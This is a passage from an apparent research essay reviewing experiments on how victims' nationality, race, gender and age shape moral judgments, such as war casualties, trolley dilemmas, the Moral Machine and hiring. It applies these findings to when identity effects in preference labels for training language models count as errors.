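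| War in Iraq | 0.3 towards accepting American deaths (within chance) | 0.6 towards accepting Iraqi deaths |

The war result does not isolate the effect of the victims' nationality, because the attackers changed as well. Conservative students may have been supporting the American army rather than placing less value on Iraqi lives. The attacker's nationality can matter a good deal. In *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts*, a survey experiment in Poland, respondents in every scenario held Russian attackers more responsible for civilian casualties than Ukrainian attackers.

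*Weighing Lives in War* gives cleaner evidence, because the attacker is always the United States. Americans who read about a fictional US operation against an important military target in Afghanistan were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American civilians. They also accepted Afghan deaths more readily than the deaths of people from a neutral country such as India. Loyalty to compatriots can't explain the difference between Afghans and Indians, but a belief that Afghan civilians are more likely to support the enemy might. In that case, respondents were again using nationality partly as a proxy for something else.

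Many of these respondents valued compatriots' lives far above foreigners' even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. In the lifeboat experiment, by contrast, almost everyone denied that the victim's race mattered. People may feel entitled to favour their own country but not a race, even though the Irvine students called nationality and race equally irrelevant. Some labellers could therefore knowingly apply a national preference.

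According to *Not Just a War Theory*, Americans are less willing to kill foreign civilians when the target is less important, and most would risk some American soldiers to avoid a larger number of foreign civilian deaths. They still give much more weight to the lives of American soldiers than to those of foreign civilians.

Leaving out the victim's identity can itself change people's judgments. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, ran five experiments with 2,204 people about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target but will also kill a bystander. Few people supported the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, and more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. The unidentified person on the footbridge also fared worse than either the man or the woman, but the bombing result has an obvious explanation, since an unknown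 bystander might be an enemy fighter.

In their last experiment, Uhlmann and colleagues tried to induce the political bias themselves. They had 92 students unscramble sentences and then judge one of the war stories. Some of the sentences contained patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal" for one group, and multicultural words such as "diversity" and "minority" for the other. When Iraqi civilians died, the patriotic group averaged 4.17 on the seven-point scale and the multicultural group 3.59. When American civilians died, there was no reliable difference (3.60 against 3.93). If a few words can change these judgements, what a labeller has just read could also alter an identity effect. But the evidence is weak, because the result only just reached significance and psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of this sort of priming.

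The key test in four of the five experiments gave a p-value between .03 and .05. With samples this small, real effects would normally produce more widely scattered p-values, including some that weren't significant. The narrow successes could be luck, or unsuccessful studies or analyses may have gone unreported. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The direction of the liberals' tilt is believable because it appeared in two different stories, but the tilt is probably smaller than the table suggests.

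### Own group and other groups

The national preference in wartime fits a broader tendency to protect one's own group. *On the wrong side of the trolley track* (Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues, 2010) varied the social groups in dilemmas where one person dies to save five. Participants found it most acceptable to save members of their own group whom they saw as warm and competent, such as Americans. They found it least acceptable to save, and most acceptable to sacrifice, people they saw as neither, such as homeless people.

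The term "outsider" is broad here. Scientific American summarises similar findings in which college-age participants were more likely to push a man described as homeless, disabled, addicted to drugs or elderly, especially when the five people to be saved were young Americans. Most Irvine students thought that a victim's age should count, and someone who saves the young over the old may be considering how many years of life each would lose. Participants may also guess that a homeless victim has fewer years left because of poor health. These results therefore mix group loyalty with beliefs about who would lose more by dying, and they can't be used to estimate the effect of nationality alone.

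In *Dying and killing*, Swann et al. (2010) gave Spanish participants trolley problems that identified the people on the tracks by nationality and let participants sacrifice themselves. Some participants were "fused" with Spain, meaning that they chose a picture in which a circle for the self lies wholly inside a circle for the country. Fusion predicted participants' answers, but a standard questionnaire about identification with the group did not.

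In one study, 207 students imagined a trolley about to kill five Europeans. They could let it run, divert it to kill one Spaniard, or jump in front of it. Among fused students, 63 per cent chose to jump, against 24 per cent of the others. Only 21 of the 207 would divert the trolley onto the Spaniard, although most people in ordinary trolley studies approve of diverting a trolley to kill one and save five. The study can't show whether this reflects reluctance to sacrifice a compatriot for foreigners, because no version put a foreigner on the side track. The chance to sacrifice oneself may also make it look worse to sacrifice anyone else.

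Another of their studies does compare two nationalities on equal terms. Five Europeans lay in the path of one trolley and five Americans in the path of another, and a participant could die to save either group or do nothing. Of 66 Spaniards, 26 chose to die for the Europeans and none for the Americans. Fused and non-fused participants did not differ in how warmly they felt towards Americans, and dislike of Americans did not explain the choices. As with the 88 per cent who chose the man on the footbridge, a forced choice like this shows little about how strong the preference is. Participants were also deciding whether to give up their own lives, which labellers are never asked to do.

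Evidence on racial own-group preference suggests a different pattern from the liberals' ratings of Chip and Tyrone. *Whose lives matter?* (Hua and Jamieson, 2022) found that people oppose a war more when they perceive its casualties as belonging to their own racial group. Uhlmann and colleagues do not report their participants' race, so readers cannot check whether the same preference affected their results. Own-group preference is unlikely to explain those results, since Black students are a small minority at Irvine. Uhlmann and colleagues instead attribute them to liberals' strong aversion to anti-Black prejudice, which the story of a sacrificed Black man triggers.

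### The politics of the judge

Research on war has also looked at how many civilian deaths people will accept in total. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States in which people on the right consistently accepted more unintended civilian deaths than people on the left. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an attacked country prepares to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area, and participants state the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

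The researchers varied the nationality of the civilians killed. Israelis read about Palestinians, Iranians or Egyptians, and Americans read about North Koreans or Iraqis. Other versions used invented countries, and participants imagined themselves as either citizens of the attacking country or outside observers. The gap between left and right appeared in every version. It was linked to the left's greater concern with preventing harm and treating individuals fairly, and hardly at all to the right's greater concern with loyalty and authority. In the last study, the researchers told participants that their own political camp either largely accepted or strongly opposed civilian casualties. This changed participants' beliefs about their camp but not their own answers.

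This gap between camps is not an identity effect, since it would remain even if both camps accepted twice as many Iranian deaths as Egyptian ones. So finding it for every nation does not show that the victims' nation had no effect on anyone's answer.

It is also compatible with the earlier result on Iraq. In that experiment, conservatives and liberals differed by about 1.2 on the researchers' index when Iraqi civilians died and by about 0.2 when American civilians died. Elad-Strenger and colleagues did not ask about attacks that kill the participants' own compatriots, and Petrova reports that they expect the pattern might change in that case. Perhaps the right's greater tolerance of civilian deaths applies mainly to foreigners, or mainly to attacks by a side it does not regard as the enemy.

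In *When ideology matters*, Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis just after a war with the Palestinians. Among those whose views on the conflict carried no moral conviction, left and right differed little or not at all in their acceptance of "collateral damage". The sample is small, but the result suggests that two pools of labellers with the same political mix could still differ if one had stronger moral feelings about the topic.

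*A Tale of Two Tweets* reports a larger experiment on a different topic, in which more than 600 people judged someone over an old offensive tweet that was either anti-Black or anti-White. On the measure of consequences, liberals averaged 4.50 for the anti-Black tweet and 3.79 for the anti-White one, while conservatives averaged 3.93 and 4.37. These opposite differences cancelled out, so the race that the tweet targeted made no reliable difference across the two groups combined. Participants did not have to weigh harm to some people against good to others, so the results don't carry over to trade-off decisions.

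## How the form of the question changes the answer

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected about 40 million judgements on whose lives to save, while the footbridge and lifeboat experiments collected dozens or hundreds. Uhlmann and colleagues usually showed each participant one victim and asked for a rating, whereas visitors to the website saw two groups and had to choose which would die. On average, visitors saved women slightly more often than men. When other researchers let people answer that a car should ignore gender, nearly everyone did.

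### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the decisions of 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. Each session on the site had 13 crashes. For each one, the visitor saw a drawing of a car with failed brakes that would kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred and could not choose a tie.

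The crashes varied in nine ways. The characters could differ in age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species (some were pets). The groups could be passengers or pedestrians, pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally, and the car could hit a group by staying on course or by swerving. In 12 of the 13 crashes, the program contrasted the groups on one feature of the characters, such as gender, and set the circumstances of the crash at random.

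From these decisions Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect of each feature. For gender, it is the probability that women survive a crash minus the probability that men do, averaged over everything else that varied:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{gender}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{women}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{men})$$

The program set the circumstances at random, so the women in these crashes were no more likely than the men to be jaywalkers or passengers, and those features can't explain the difference. In a choice between women and men, exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to one. An effect of 0.12 means women survived about 56 per cent of the time and men about 44 per cent.

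*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the effects for all nine features. The table gives the four that concern personal characteristics, with the percentages they imply.

| Feature | Who fared better | Effect | How often that group survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Young over elderly | 0.49 | about 75% |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | about 68% |
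| Fitness | Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |

The effect for saving more lives was 0.51, so on this measure visitors gave youth almost as much weight as numbers.

These averages don't show how many people care about each feature. An effect of 0.12 could come from 12 per cent of visitors always saving the women and 88 per cent ignoring gender, or from everyone leaning slightly towards saving women. For the age effect, though, people who leaned towards the young must have made at least 49 per cent of the decisions, because even someone who saves the young every time contributes an effect of only 1.

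Almost half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. Both men and women favoured women, men by 0.06 less, whereas men in the workplace experiment showed no reliable preference for either sex. Visitors in nearly every country favoured women, and more strongly where women's health and survival prospects are better. Visitors from economically unequal countries gave more weight to social status. Awad and colleagues warn that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries, so the national comparisons are rough.

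### An answer that ignores gender

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that people who must choose which of two groups to kill cannot say that the difference between the groups should not count. They asked 2,352 Americans and Britons, in roughly representative samples, how self-driving cars should behave. Each question concerned one feature. On gender, about half of the participants could answer only that the car should kill men to save women, or kill women to save men. The rest could also answer that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

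When people had to choose between saving the men and saving the women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so. Each person was randomly assigned one form of the question, so the two groups should have held much the same views. In that case, at least 85.6 per cent of people would save the women if they had to choose and would also prefer a car that ignores gender, because only 12.3 per cent would save the men and only 2.1 per cent would turn down equal treatment. Most of the people who saved the women were therefore breaking what they regarded as a tie.

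The answers to Bigman and Gray's two-option questions match the Moral Machine's results in direction, but for gender the match is not as close as Bigman and Gray suggest. Women survived only about 56 per cent of the time on the Moral Machine website, a weaker preference than Bigman and Gray found. The samples differ, but a more likely reason is that visitors to the website had other factors to consider. Someone with no view on gender could save whoever was crossing legally, or always let the car go straight on. Bigman and Gray asked about gender by itself, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

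Equal treatment was less popular when the question was about age than when it was about gender. When people could choose only between saving children and saving elderly people, 96.1 per cent saved the children. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3 per cent did so, while 22.2 per cent still saved the children and 0.5 per cent saved the elderly people. So a sizeable minority thinks that age should count, while hardly anyone says so about gender.

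Bigman and Gray suspected that people might like the third answer because it did not mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even so, 92.6 per cent chose it for gender, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for social status. The main exception was law-breaking, where 53.1 per cent wanted to spare people who obeyed the law.

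In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the circumstances of a crash, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The car that ignores personal features was chosen by 89.9 per cent of participants. This shows a clear preference against using these features together, but reveals little about age alone. Someone who would save a child before a pensioner, but is appalled by saving an executive before a homeless person, would probably also reject the car that uses personal features.

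### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that the method of asking can change the results but criticized Bigman and Gray's alternative. In Bigman and Gray's first study, two of the answers used the word "kill" but the equal-treatment option did not, which made that option sound harmless. It could just as accurately have described a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Blunter wording in Bigman and Gray's second study cut the share choosing equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

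Gender was not one of those questions. The share for gender fell by about five points, from 97.9 to 92.6 per cent, so the missing word explains very little of the result. For age it fell by 16 points, from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. But the participants changed along with the wording. Bigman and Gray recruited their first sample to resemble the American and British populations and their second from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so part of the drop may be due to the change in participants.

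Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could express indifference to gender by ignoring it. The two outcomes of each crash differed in at least two ways, so visitors always had something else to decide by, and gender would have had no effect if everyone had ignored it. This is a fair point, and it makes the website's result for gender easier to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's. A population in which nine people in ten ignore gender and the tenth always saves the women would produce an effect of 0.1, close to the 0.12 the website recorded.

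The reply included new data from sliders that visitors could set for each of the nine features after judging 13 crashes. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant that both should count equally. Answers from the 585,531 people who used the sliders leaned clearly towards the young, which matched the strong preference in the crash judgments. On gender, the most common answer was that men and women should count equally.

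Each slider started roughly where the visitor's own choices in the crashes implied, rather than at the midpoint, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict those choices. This reluctance probably had some effect, and it could have inflated the preference for the young. But more than 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, and on social status they did depart from their earlier choices. The two teams disagree mainly about age. They hardly disagree on gender, since both found that equality was the most popular answer once people could give it.

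Social status was the only feature on which Awad and colleagues found a clear gap between what visitors chose and what they said they wanted. In the crashes visitors favoured people of higher status, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues think the choices may reflect implicit bias, and that the visitors would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it.

Researchers who compare language models with people still use the choices as the human standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model by the distance between its nine effects and the human ones. A model that ignored social status would be 0.35 away from the human figure for status, although visitors asked for equal treatment when they could. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ranks countries by the strength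 of their Moral Machine preferences, including the one for higher status, and tests whether models follow the ranking.

### What people mean by equal treatment

The phrase "treat equally" is also vague. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7 per cent of people chose equal treatment even when the question was whether to save more people or fewer. They may have meant that the car should toss a coin, but then the larger group would die half of the time, and only 0.3 per cent of people said they wanted to save the smaller group. Or they may have meant that each person should count the same, which on one reading is a reason to save more people.

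In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (*Analysis*, 2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman agree that the Moral Machine was wrong to leave out a third answer, but they think "equality" is a poor name for it. They argue that people want impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, meaning that a certain kind of consideration has no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out choosing by gender, but it doesn't determine what the car should do, so the car also needs a decision rule. It could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or stay on course whoever is in the way.

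These rules can give different results. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is standing where it would swerve. If the rule is to stay on course, the woman dies. That rule is impartial because her gender plays no part, but it doesn't give her an equal chance of surviving, as a random choice would. If a mother and child are both in the path and the car can avoid only one of them by swerving, staying on course kills both, so a sensible policy may have to combine rules.

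Paulo and colleagues tested the rules on 102 people, who each answered nine questions about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each question offered the two possible victims and one of the three rules as answers. Staying on course was chosen over either victim 76 per cent of the time, random choice 67 per cent and alternation 61 per cent. Staying on course may have led partly because people are generally reluctant to cause a death by acting, which has nothing to do with impartiality. But random choice and alternation also won majorities overall, and neither rules out causing a death by acting.

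The table compares these results with Bigman and Gray's. It shows the percentage of people who chose the third answer under each wording.

| What the third answer offered | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9 | 77.3 |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5 | 41.2 |

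Support for ignoring gender barely depends on the wording, but support for ignoring age halves as the answer becomes more concrete. When the third answer spelled out a rule, 59 per cent of people preferred to save the child. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the framing is responsible, since their participants never saw the word "equally" and had to judge a rule. It may also be that people approve of equal treatment in general until they read that the car will run over a child every other time. For status, 73.5 per cent chose a rule, a result between those for gender and age. The sample is small, and the three samples are not strictly comparable.

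### One case at a time or two together

The Moral Machine differs from the workplace and lifeboat experiments in two ways. Its visitors saw both groups at once, and they had to pick one. Research on consumer and hiring decisions helps separate the effect of seeing both groups from the effect of having to pick.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed studies in which people preferred one option when they saw both together and the other when they saw each alone. In one study, students said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, while those who saw both offered more for the longer one.

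Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easy each feature is to judge. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it by the cover. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and takes that into account.

Researchers tested this explanation with two CD players. One held 20 discs. The other held five but had less distortion, given as a percentage that most people couldn't interpret. Students who saw only one player offered an average of $256 for the 20-disc model and $212 for the one with clearer sound. Students who saw both offered $204 for the 20-disc model and $228 for the other. The researchers then told other students the range of distortion among players on the market, so that they could interpret the percentage without comparing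 two players. The reversal disappeared, and students offered more for the player with clearer sound whether they saw one or both.

The same reasoning may apply to trade-off decisions. A reader of the workplace story has little idea whether a 36 per cent cut in harassment is impressive for such a programme, but knows at once that men, not women, are the ones who suffer. Hsee and colleagues note that features with only two possible values, like a torn or an intact cover, are usually easy to judge alone because people already know the alternative. Gender in these stories is such a feature, though unlike a torn cover it is not plainly good or bad. If the explanation carries over, people who see a single version will give identity too much weight because the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

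In a hiring experiment, gender had less influence when employers compared candidates side by side. For *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) had 554 American students act as employers, paid according to how well the person they hired did in a second round of sums or word puzzles. They knew the candidate's gender, the candidate's first-round score, which was either 9 or 10, and the average, which was 10. They could also turn the candidate down and take a random person instead. Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman with different scores.

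In the sums task, 65 per cent of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44 per cent of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw both candidates, 3 per cent chose the man and 57 per cent chose the woman. Across both tasks, employers who saw one candidate hired a candidate whose sex fit the stereotype (men for sums, women for word puzzles) 66 per cent of the time. When employers saw two candidates, 32 per cent chose the one whose sex fit the stereotype and 31 per cent chose the other.

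The employers seem to have used gender as a clue to ability, although men and women did about equally well. In a further test, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the candidate's actual second-round score, which would determine the employers' pay. Candidates whose sex fit the stereotype for the task then had almost no advantage (46 against 43 per cent). So the gap among employers who saw one candidate came from a mistaken belief that gender predicted performance, not from a dislike of hiring women for arithmetic. Seeing two candidates may have helped because employers thought more carefully, or because the second score gave them a reason to doubt the stereotype. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

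### When a side-by-side view brings identity out

The hiring experiment does not show that a side-by-side view always reduces an identity effect. The candidates had different scores, so an employer who wanted to disregard gender could choose by score, and an employer who liked neither candidate could decline both. In the footbridge dilemma, participants had to push one of two bystanders who differed only in gender. There, 88 per cent chose to push the man, although separate ratings hardly differed.

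Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that people may overlook a characteristic when they see one option but find it decisive when they see two. This usually happens because comparison makes the characteristic easier to judge. Identity can also become decisive because a perfectly matched pair leaves no other basis for choosing. The more closely researchers match the two versions, the more likely it is that a forced choice depends on identity, even for people who give it almost no weight.

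Seeing both versions also shows people that only identity has changed. Max Bazerman, one of the researchers in the hiring experiment, and others have proposed that people follow what they want when they see one option and what they think they should do when they can compare. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for some decisions, but point out that it is often hard to tell beforehand which consideration is the "want" and which is the "should". This is easier for a victim's race or gender, since most people say that these should not count. Someone who would judge a programme less harshly because it hurts men can notice and correct the inconsistency when both versions are on the page.

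People can make that correction only if the question lets them treat both groups equally or decide on some basis other than identity. Students who rated both versions of the trolley story, or both patients in the hospital study, could give the same score twice, and most did. People answering Bigman and Gray's three-option question could choose equal treatment. Visitors to the Moral Machine could decide by the traffic lights. In each of these cases people saw both groups, and the effect of identity was small or absent. The effect was large only where people had to choose and had no basis for choosing except identity.

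### What each format measures

Separate ratings measure how identity affects a judgement when people aren't comparing options. They can reveal tendencies that people would disown, but they will also reflect whatever people infer from identity, such as the employers' beliefs about arithmetic ability. Small effects are easy to miss, as with the footbridge ratings.

A forced choice between matched people measures which way a group leans when it has no other reason to decide. It shows little about how strongly they lean, and it can't show whether they think the leaning should guide a decision, as the 87.7 and 97.9 per cent in Bigman and Gray's study show. The Moral Machine also forces a choice, but it varies other features at the same time, so its gender effect is a better guide to strength, although only relative to the other features its designers included.

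An equal-treatment option measures the rule that people endorse. Awad and colleagues are right that it invites socially approved answers, and the wording greatly affects answers about age. Choosing the option also doesn't prove that someone would be even-handed in practice, since liberals' ratings in the lifeboat experiment differed by race even though they denied it. A person can sincerely want a car to ignore gender and still rate the workplace programme more highly when it hurts men.

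Awad and colleagues leave open whether the different methods measure one stable set of preferences or different parts of an inconsistent set. For gender, the results fit together reasonably well if most people lean weakly towards protecting women but firmly believe that gender should not decide who lives. They would then follow that belief when the question lets them, and the leaning would affect their answers when it doesn't or when they don't notice the leaning. The results for age have no equally simple explanation, because many people think it is right to save the young.

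Preference labels can take any of these forms. In the workplace example, the labeller compares two drafts that both concern men or both concern women. This amounts to a separate rating of each identity, and the labeller has no reason to think about the other version. But suppose a user asks whether a man or a woman should get the only ventilator when both are dying, and one draft recommends the man and the other the woman. The labeller must then make a forced choice between identities. If labellers split 87.7 to 12.3, as Bigman and Gray's participants did, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 1.96. The 56 to 44 split from the Moral Machine gives a gap of only 0.24. The first gap is eight times the second, even though people's regard for men and women could be the same in both cases.

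## When an identity effect in a label counts as an error

Suppose 88% of labellers choose the draft that gives a hospital's last ventilator to a woman rather than a man. A developer can't decide from that number alone whether to correct these labels or train on them. Kelly defines a bias as a systematic departure from a standard, so someone has to choose a standard before calling the preference a bias. Developers could take the standard from the principles that labellers declare, from rules of their own, or from law and public codes of ethics.

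The same label can be an error under one of these standards but not under another, as in these three hard cases. In the child case, an eight-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same chance of surviving intensive care will both die without a ventilator, and only one is available. In the pregnancy case, the patients are two 30-year-old women, also with equal chances, and one is pregnant. In the drug trial, a company must decide whether men or women take the first doses of a drug that could cause lasting injury. The drug is for a disease that affects both sexes equally. In each case, the labeller must choose between two drafts that favour opposite sides.

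### Principles that labellers declare

A kidney exchange lets patients swap willing donors who are incompatible with them. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Eighty said that age ought to count and 10 that it ought not, while most did not accept race as a factor. Another 289 people then chose between patients who differed only in age, drinking and past skin cancer.

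By this standard, favouring the child is not an error. The figure of 80 is probably inflated, because the researchers had mentioned age as an example, but most of the Irvine students in the earlier pre-test also did not call age irrelevant. Most of those students did call gender irrelevant, so a tendency to use men in the drug trial would be an error. The pregnancy case has no clear answer. Eighteen of the kidney participants said that having dependants should count and five said that it should not. Most did not mention dependants, but they could name only four attributes, so the omission does not show what they thought. Some people would also not call a fetus a dependant.

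A declared principle also covers whether an attribute may count, but not how much. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to participants' choices, using scores that correspond to $e^r$ in the notation used earlier. The fitted model gave a score of 1 to a 30-year-old patient who rarely drank and had no other illness, and 0.07 to a 70-year-old with the same history. It therefore predicts that $1/(1 + 0.07)$, or about 93 per cent, of people would choose the younger patient. What the participants declared doesn't show whether that share is too high.

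The size of an identity effect matters even when developers give such preferences a minor role. Freedman and colleagues used patients' scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. In their simulations, patients with the highest score still found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest.

Whether an identity effect counts as an error also depends on whose principles apply. The people who declared their principles were not the people who chose, and the 10 who rejected age as a criterion were in the minority. A labeller who agrees with those 10 and picks the older patient breaks the group's principle while following their own.

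### Rules that designers write

A developer could settle the cases in advance through the instruction it gives labellers. If the instruction is to save the most years of life, choosing the 80-year-old is always a mistake. If it is to consider only the chance of survival, either choice is compatible with it, because the two patients have the same chance. The error then lies in the pattern of labels. Labellers who followed the instruction would choose the child about half the time, so a 90 per cent share means that many labellers went by something else.

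Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers who had labellers apply the researchers' judgement when training InstructGPT, an early model built with human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered questions about unusual cases in a shared chat room, and screened labellers using a threshold of 75 per cent agreement with their own labels.

Checks like these can't reveal a bias that the designers share. If the designers would also send men into the drug trial first, labellers who make that choice will pass the test, and their identity effect will look like careful work. Sometimes there is no rule to check against. In another project that Coyne discusses, Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so no identity effect in those labels, however large, breaks a designer's rule.

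### Law and public codes

The most explicit public rule on the subject comes from Germany and concerns self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), 14 experts appointed by the transport minister, concluded that software must never distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The German parliament later added a similar rule to the road traffic act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), which bars a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system from weighting human lives by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one or another.

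The commission drew on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. The commission still allowed that software might reduce total casualties, if it lowers the risk to every road user equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. Its members could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. Choosing which of two dying patients gets the only ventilator is closer to that unresolved case than to swerving a car into a bystander.

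Germany also had a rule for hospitals. According to the news site osna.fm, doctors who ran short of intensive care had to prioritise patients by their short-term chance of survival, and could not consider age, gender or disability. Under that rule, favouring the child at all would have been an error, and favouring the pregnant woman probably would have been too. The constitutional court then struck the rule down, finding that it violated the occupational freedom of health workers, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025). Germany's federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities stressed in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court ruled on formal grounds. It found that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule, and did not examine the rule's content.

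A developer who judged labels by the hospital rule would have lost that standard in November 2025, for reasons unrelated to whether age should matter. The standard also varies by field, since a ban on weighing age in a crash doesn't settle whether age should count in allocating ventilators or choosing trial participants.

The law sometimes takes identity into account. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) points out that American law generally prohibits discrimination but makes exceptions for genuine job requirements, national security and remedying past discrimination. The compulsory draft, for example, applies only to men, so labellers who send men into danger first in a draft scenario are describing the law correctly, whether or not the law is fair.

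### What the label is for

The standard for error depends on why developers collect the labels. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of a labeller's judgement, which treat it as an extension of the designers' judgement, as evidence, or as an authority. These accounts lead to different conclusions about the same data. Suppose that 70 of 100 labellers pick the draft that starts the drug trial with men. The table applies the accounts to that split and, like Coyne, divides the evidence account in two.

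| What the labels are for | When the 70–30 split is an error | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers would have answered differently | Comparison with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Men do not in fact face less risk from the drug | Agreement among people with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about the community's views | The community does not split 70–30 | Comparison of the labellers with the population |
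| Exercising authority | The labellers are not representative, or their view is not a reasonable one | Examination of how developers chose the labellers |

Adding labellers doesn't correct a factual error if they share the false belief behind it. Participants in the shock experiments believed that men tolerate pain much better than women, and a large crowd with that belief would make the same error. If the drug could harm an undetected pregnancy, though, the 70 might be right, and medical evidence would be a better guide to that than their agreement.

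When developers use labels to learn what a community thinks, the way they combine the labels can create an error that no labeller made. Suppose five labellers judge each pair, and each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing men. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the recorded label favours men about 84 per cent of the time. For this use, Coyne therefore recommends recording the percentage of labellers who chose each option instead of the majority's choice.

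On the authority account, the 70 votes for men could be a legitimate decision. Coyne compares a pool with this kind of authority to a small legislature. The pool must be a random or representative selection of the public, the designers must consent to follow its decisions, and those decisions must still express a reasonable view of the question.

The comparison with a legislature also suggests that people have to know what they are voting on. Labellers who choose between men and women for the trial can see that sex is at issue. In the workplace case, each labeller sees only one version, so no labeller chose the gap, which appears only when someone compares the two sets of labels. Many of the labellers might reject it if they saw it, as the participants in the lifeboat experiment denied that race had mattered. The authority account justifies an open preference for saving the child much better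 than it justifies a gap of this kind.

Coyne advises choosing an account based on the question. Evidence suits questions with an independent answer. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, designers can impose their own judgement or let a representative group decide. High stakes favour the group, but the need for someone to be accountable for mistakes favours the designers. Coyne also recommends separating questions that a single label combines. In the child case, doctors could estimate each patient's chance of survival, and a sample of the public could decide whether remaining years should count.

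Most existing preference data would not qualify as a public vote, because developers rely heavily on paid online workers, few datasets are representative, and designers seldom explicitly agree to be bound by the results. Coyne warns of developers who present labels as the public's decision while keeping control by choosing the labellers and writing their instructions. A developer who drops labellers for disagreeing with the company can't defend an identity effect as the public's decision.

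### Age, vulnerability and past injustice

Some identity effects may be responses to facts that ought to matter. The usual defence of favouring the child is that the child has more years to lose. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists bioethicists' main principles for allocating scarce treatment as maximising benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off. Maximising benefit favours the child if benefit means years of life, but not if it means lives saved. Priority for the worst off favours the child if the worst off are those who have lived least, while equal treatment suggests a lottery.

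Counting remaining years has consequences that many of its supporters would reject. Women live longer than men on average, so it favours a woman of 40 over a man of 40, although nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted self-driving cars to ignore gender. It also favours the rich wherever they outlive the poor. Someone who accepts the argument only for age needs another reason to treat age differently from gender and wealth.

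One such reason is that people pass through every age but usually keep the same sex. A rule that favours the young gives everyone the same protection at the same stage of life, much as the German commission thought vaccination was in everyone's interest beforehand, whereas a rule that favours women leaves men worse off throughout their lives. This answers the objection about gender well, but it is less comforting to someone who is already 80 when the rule begins and never had its protection as a child.

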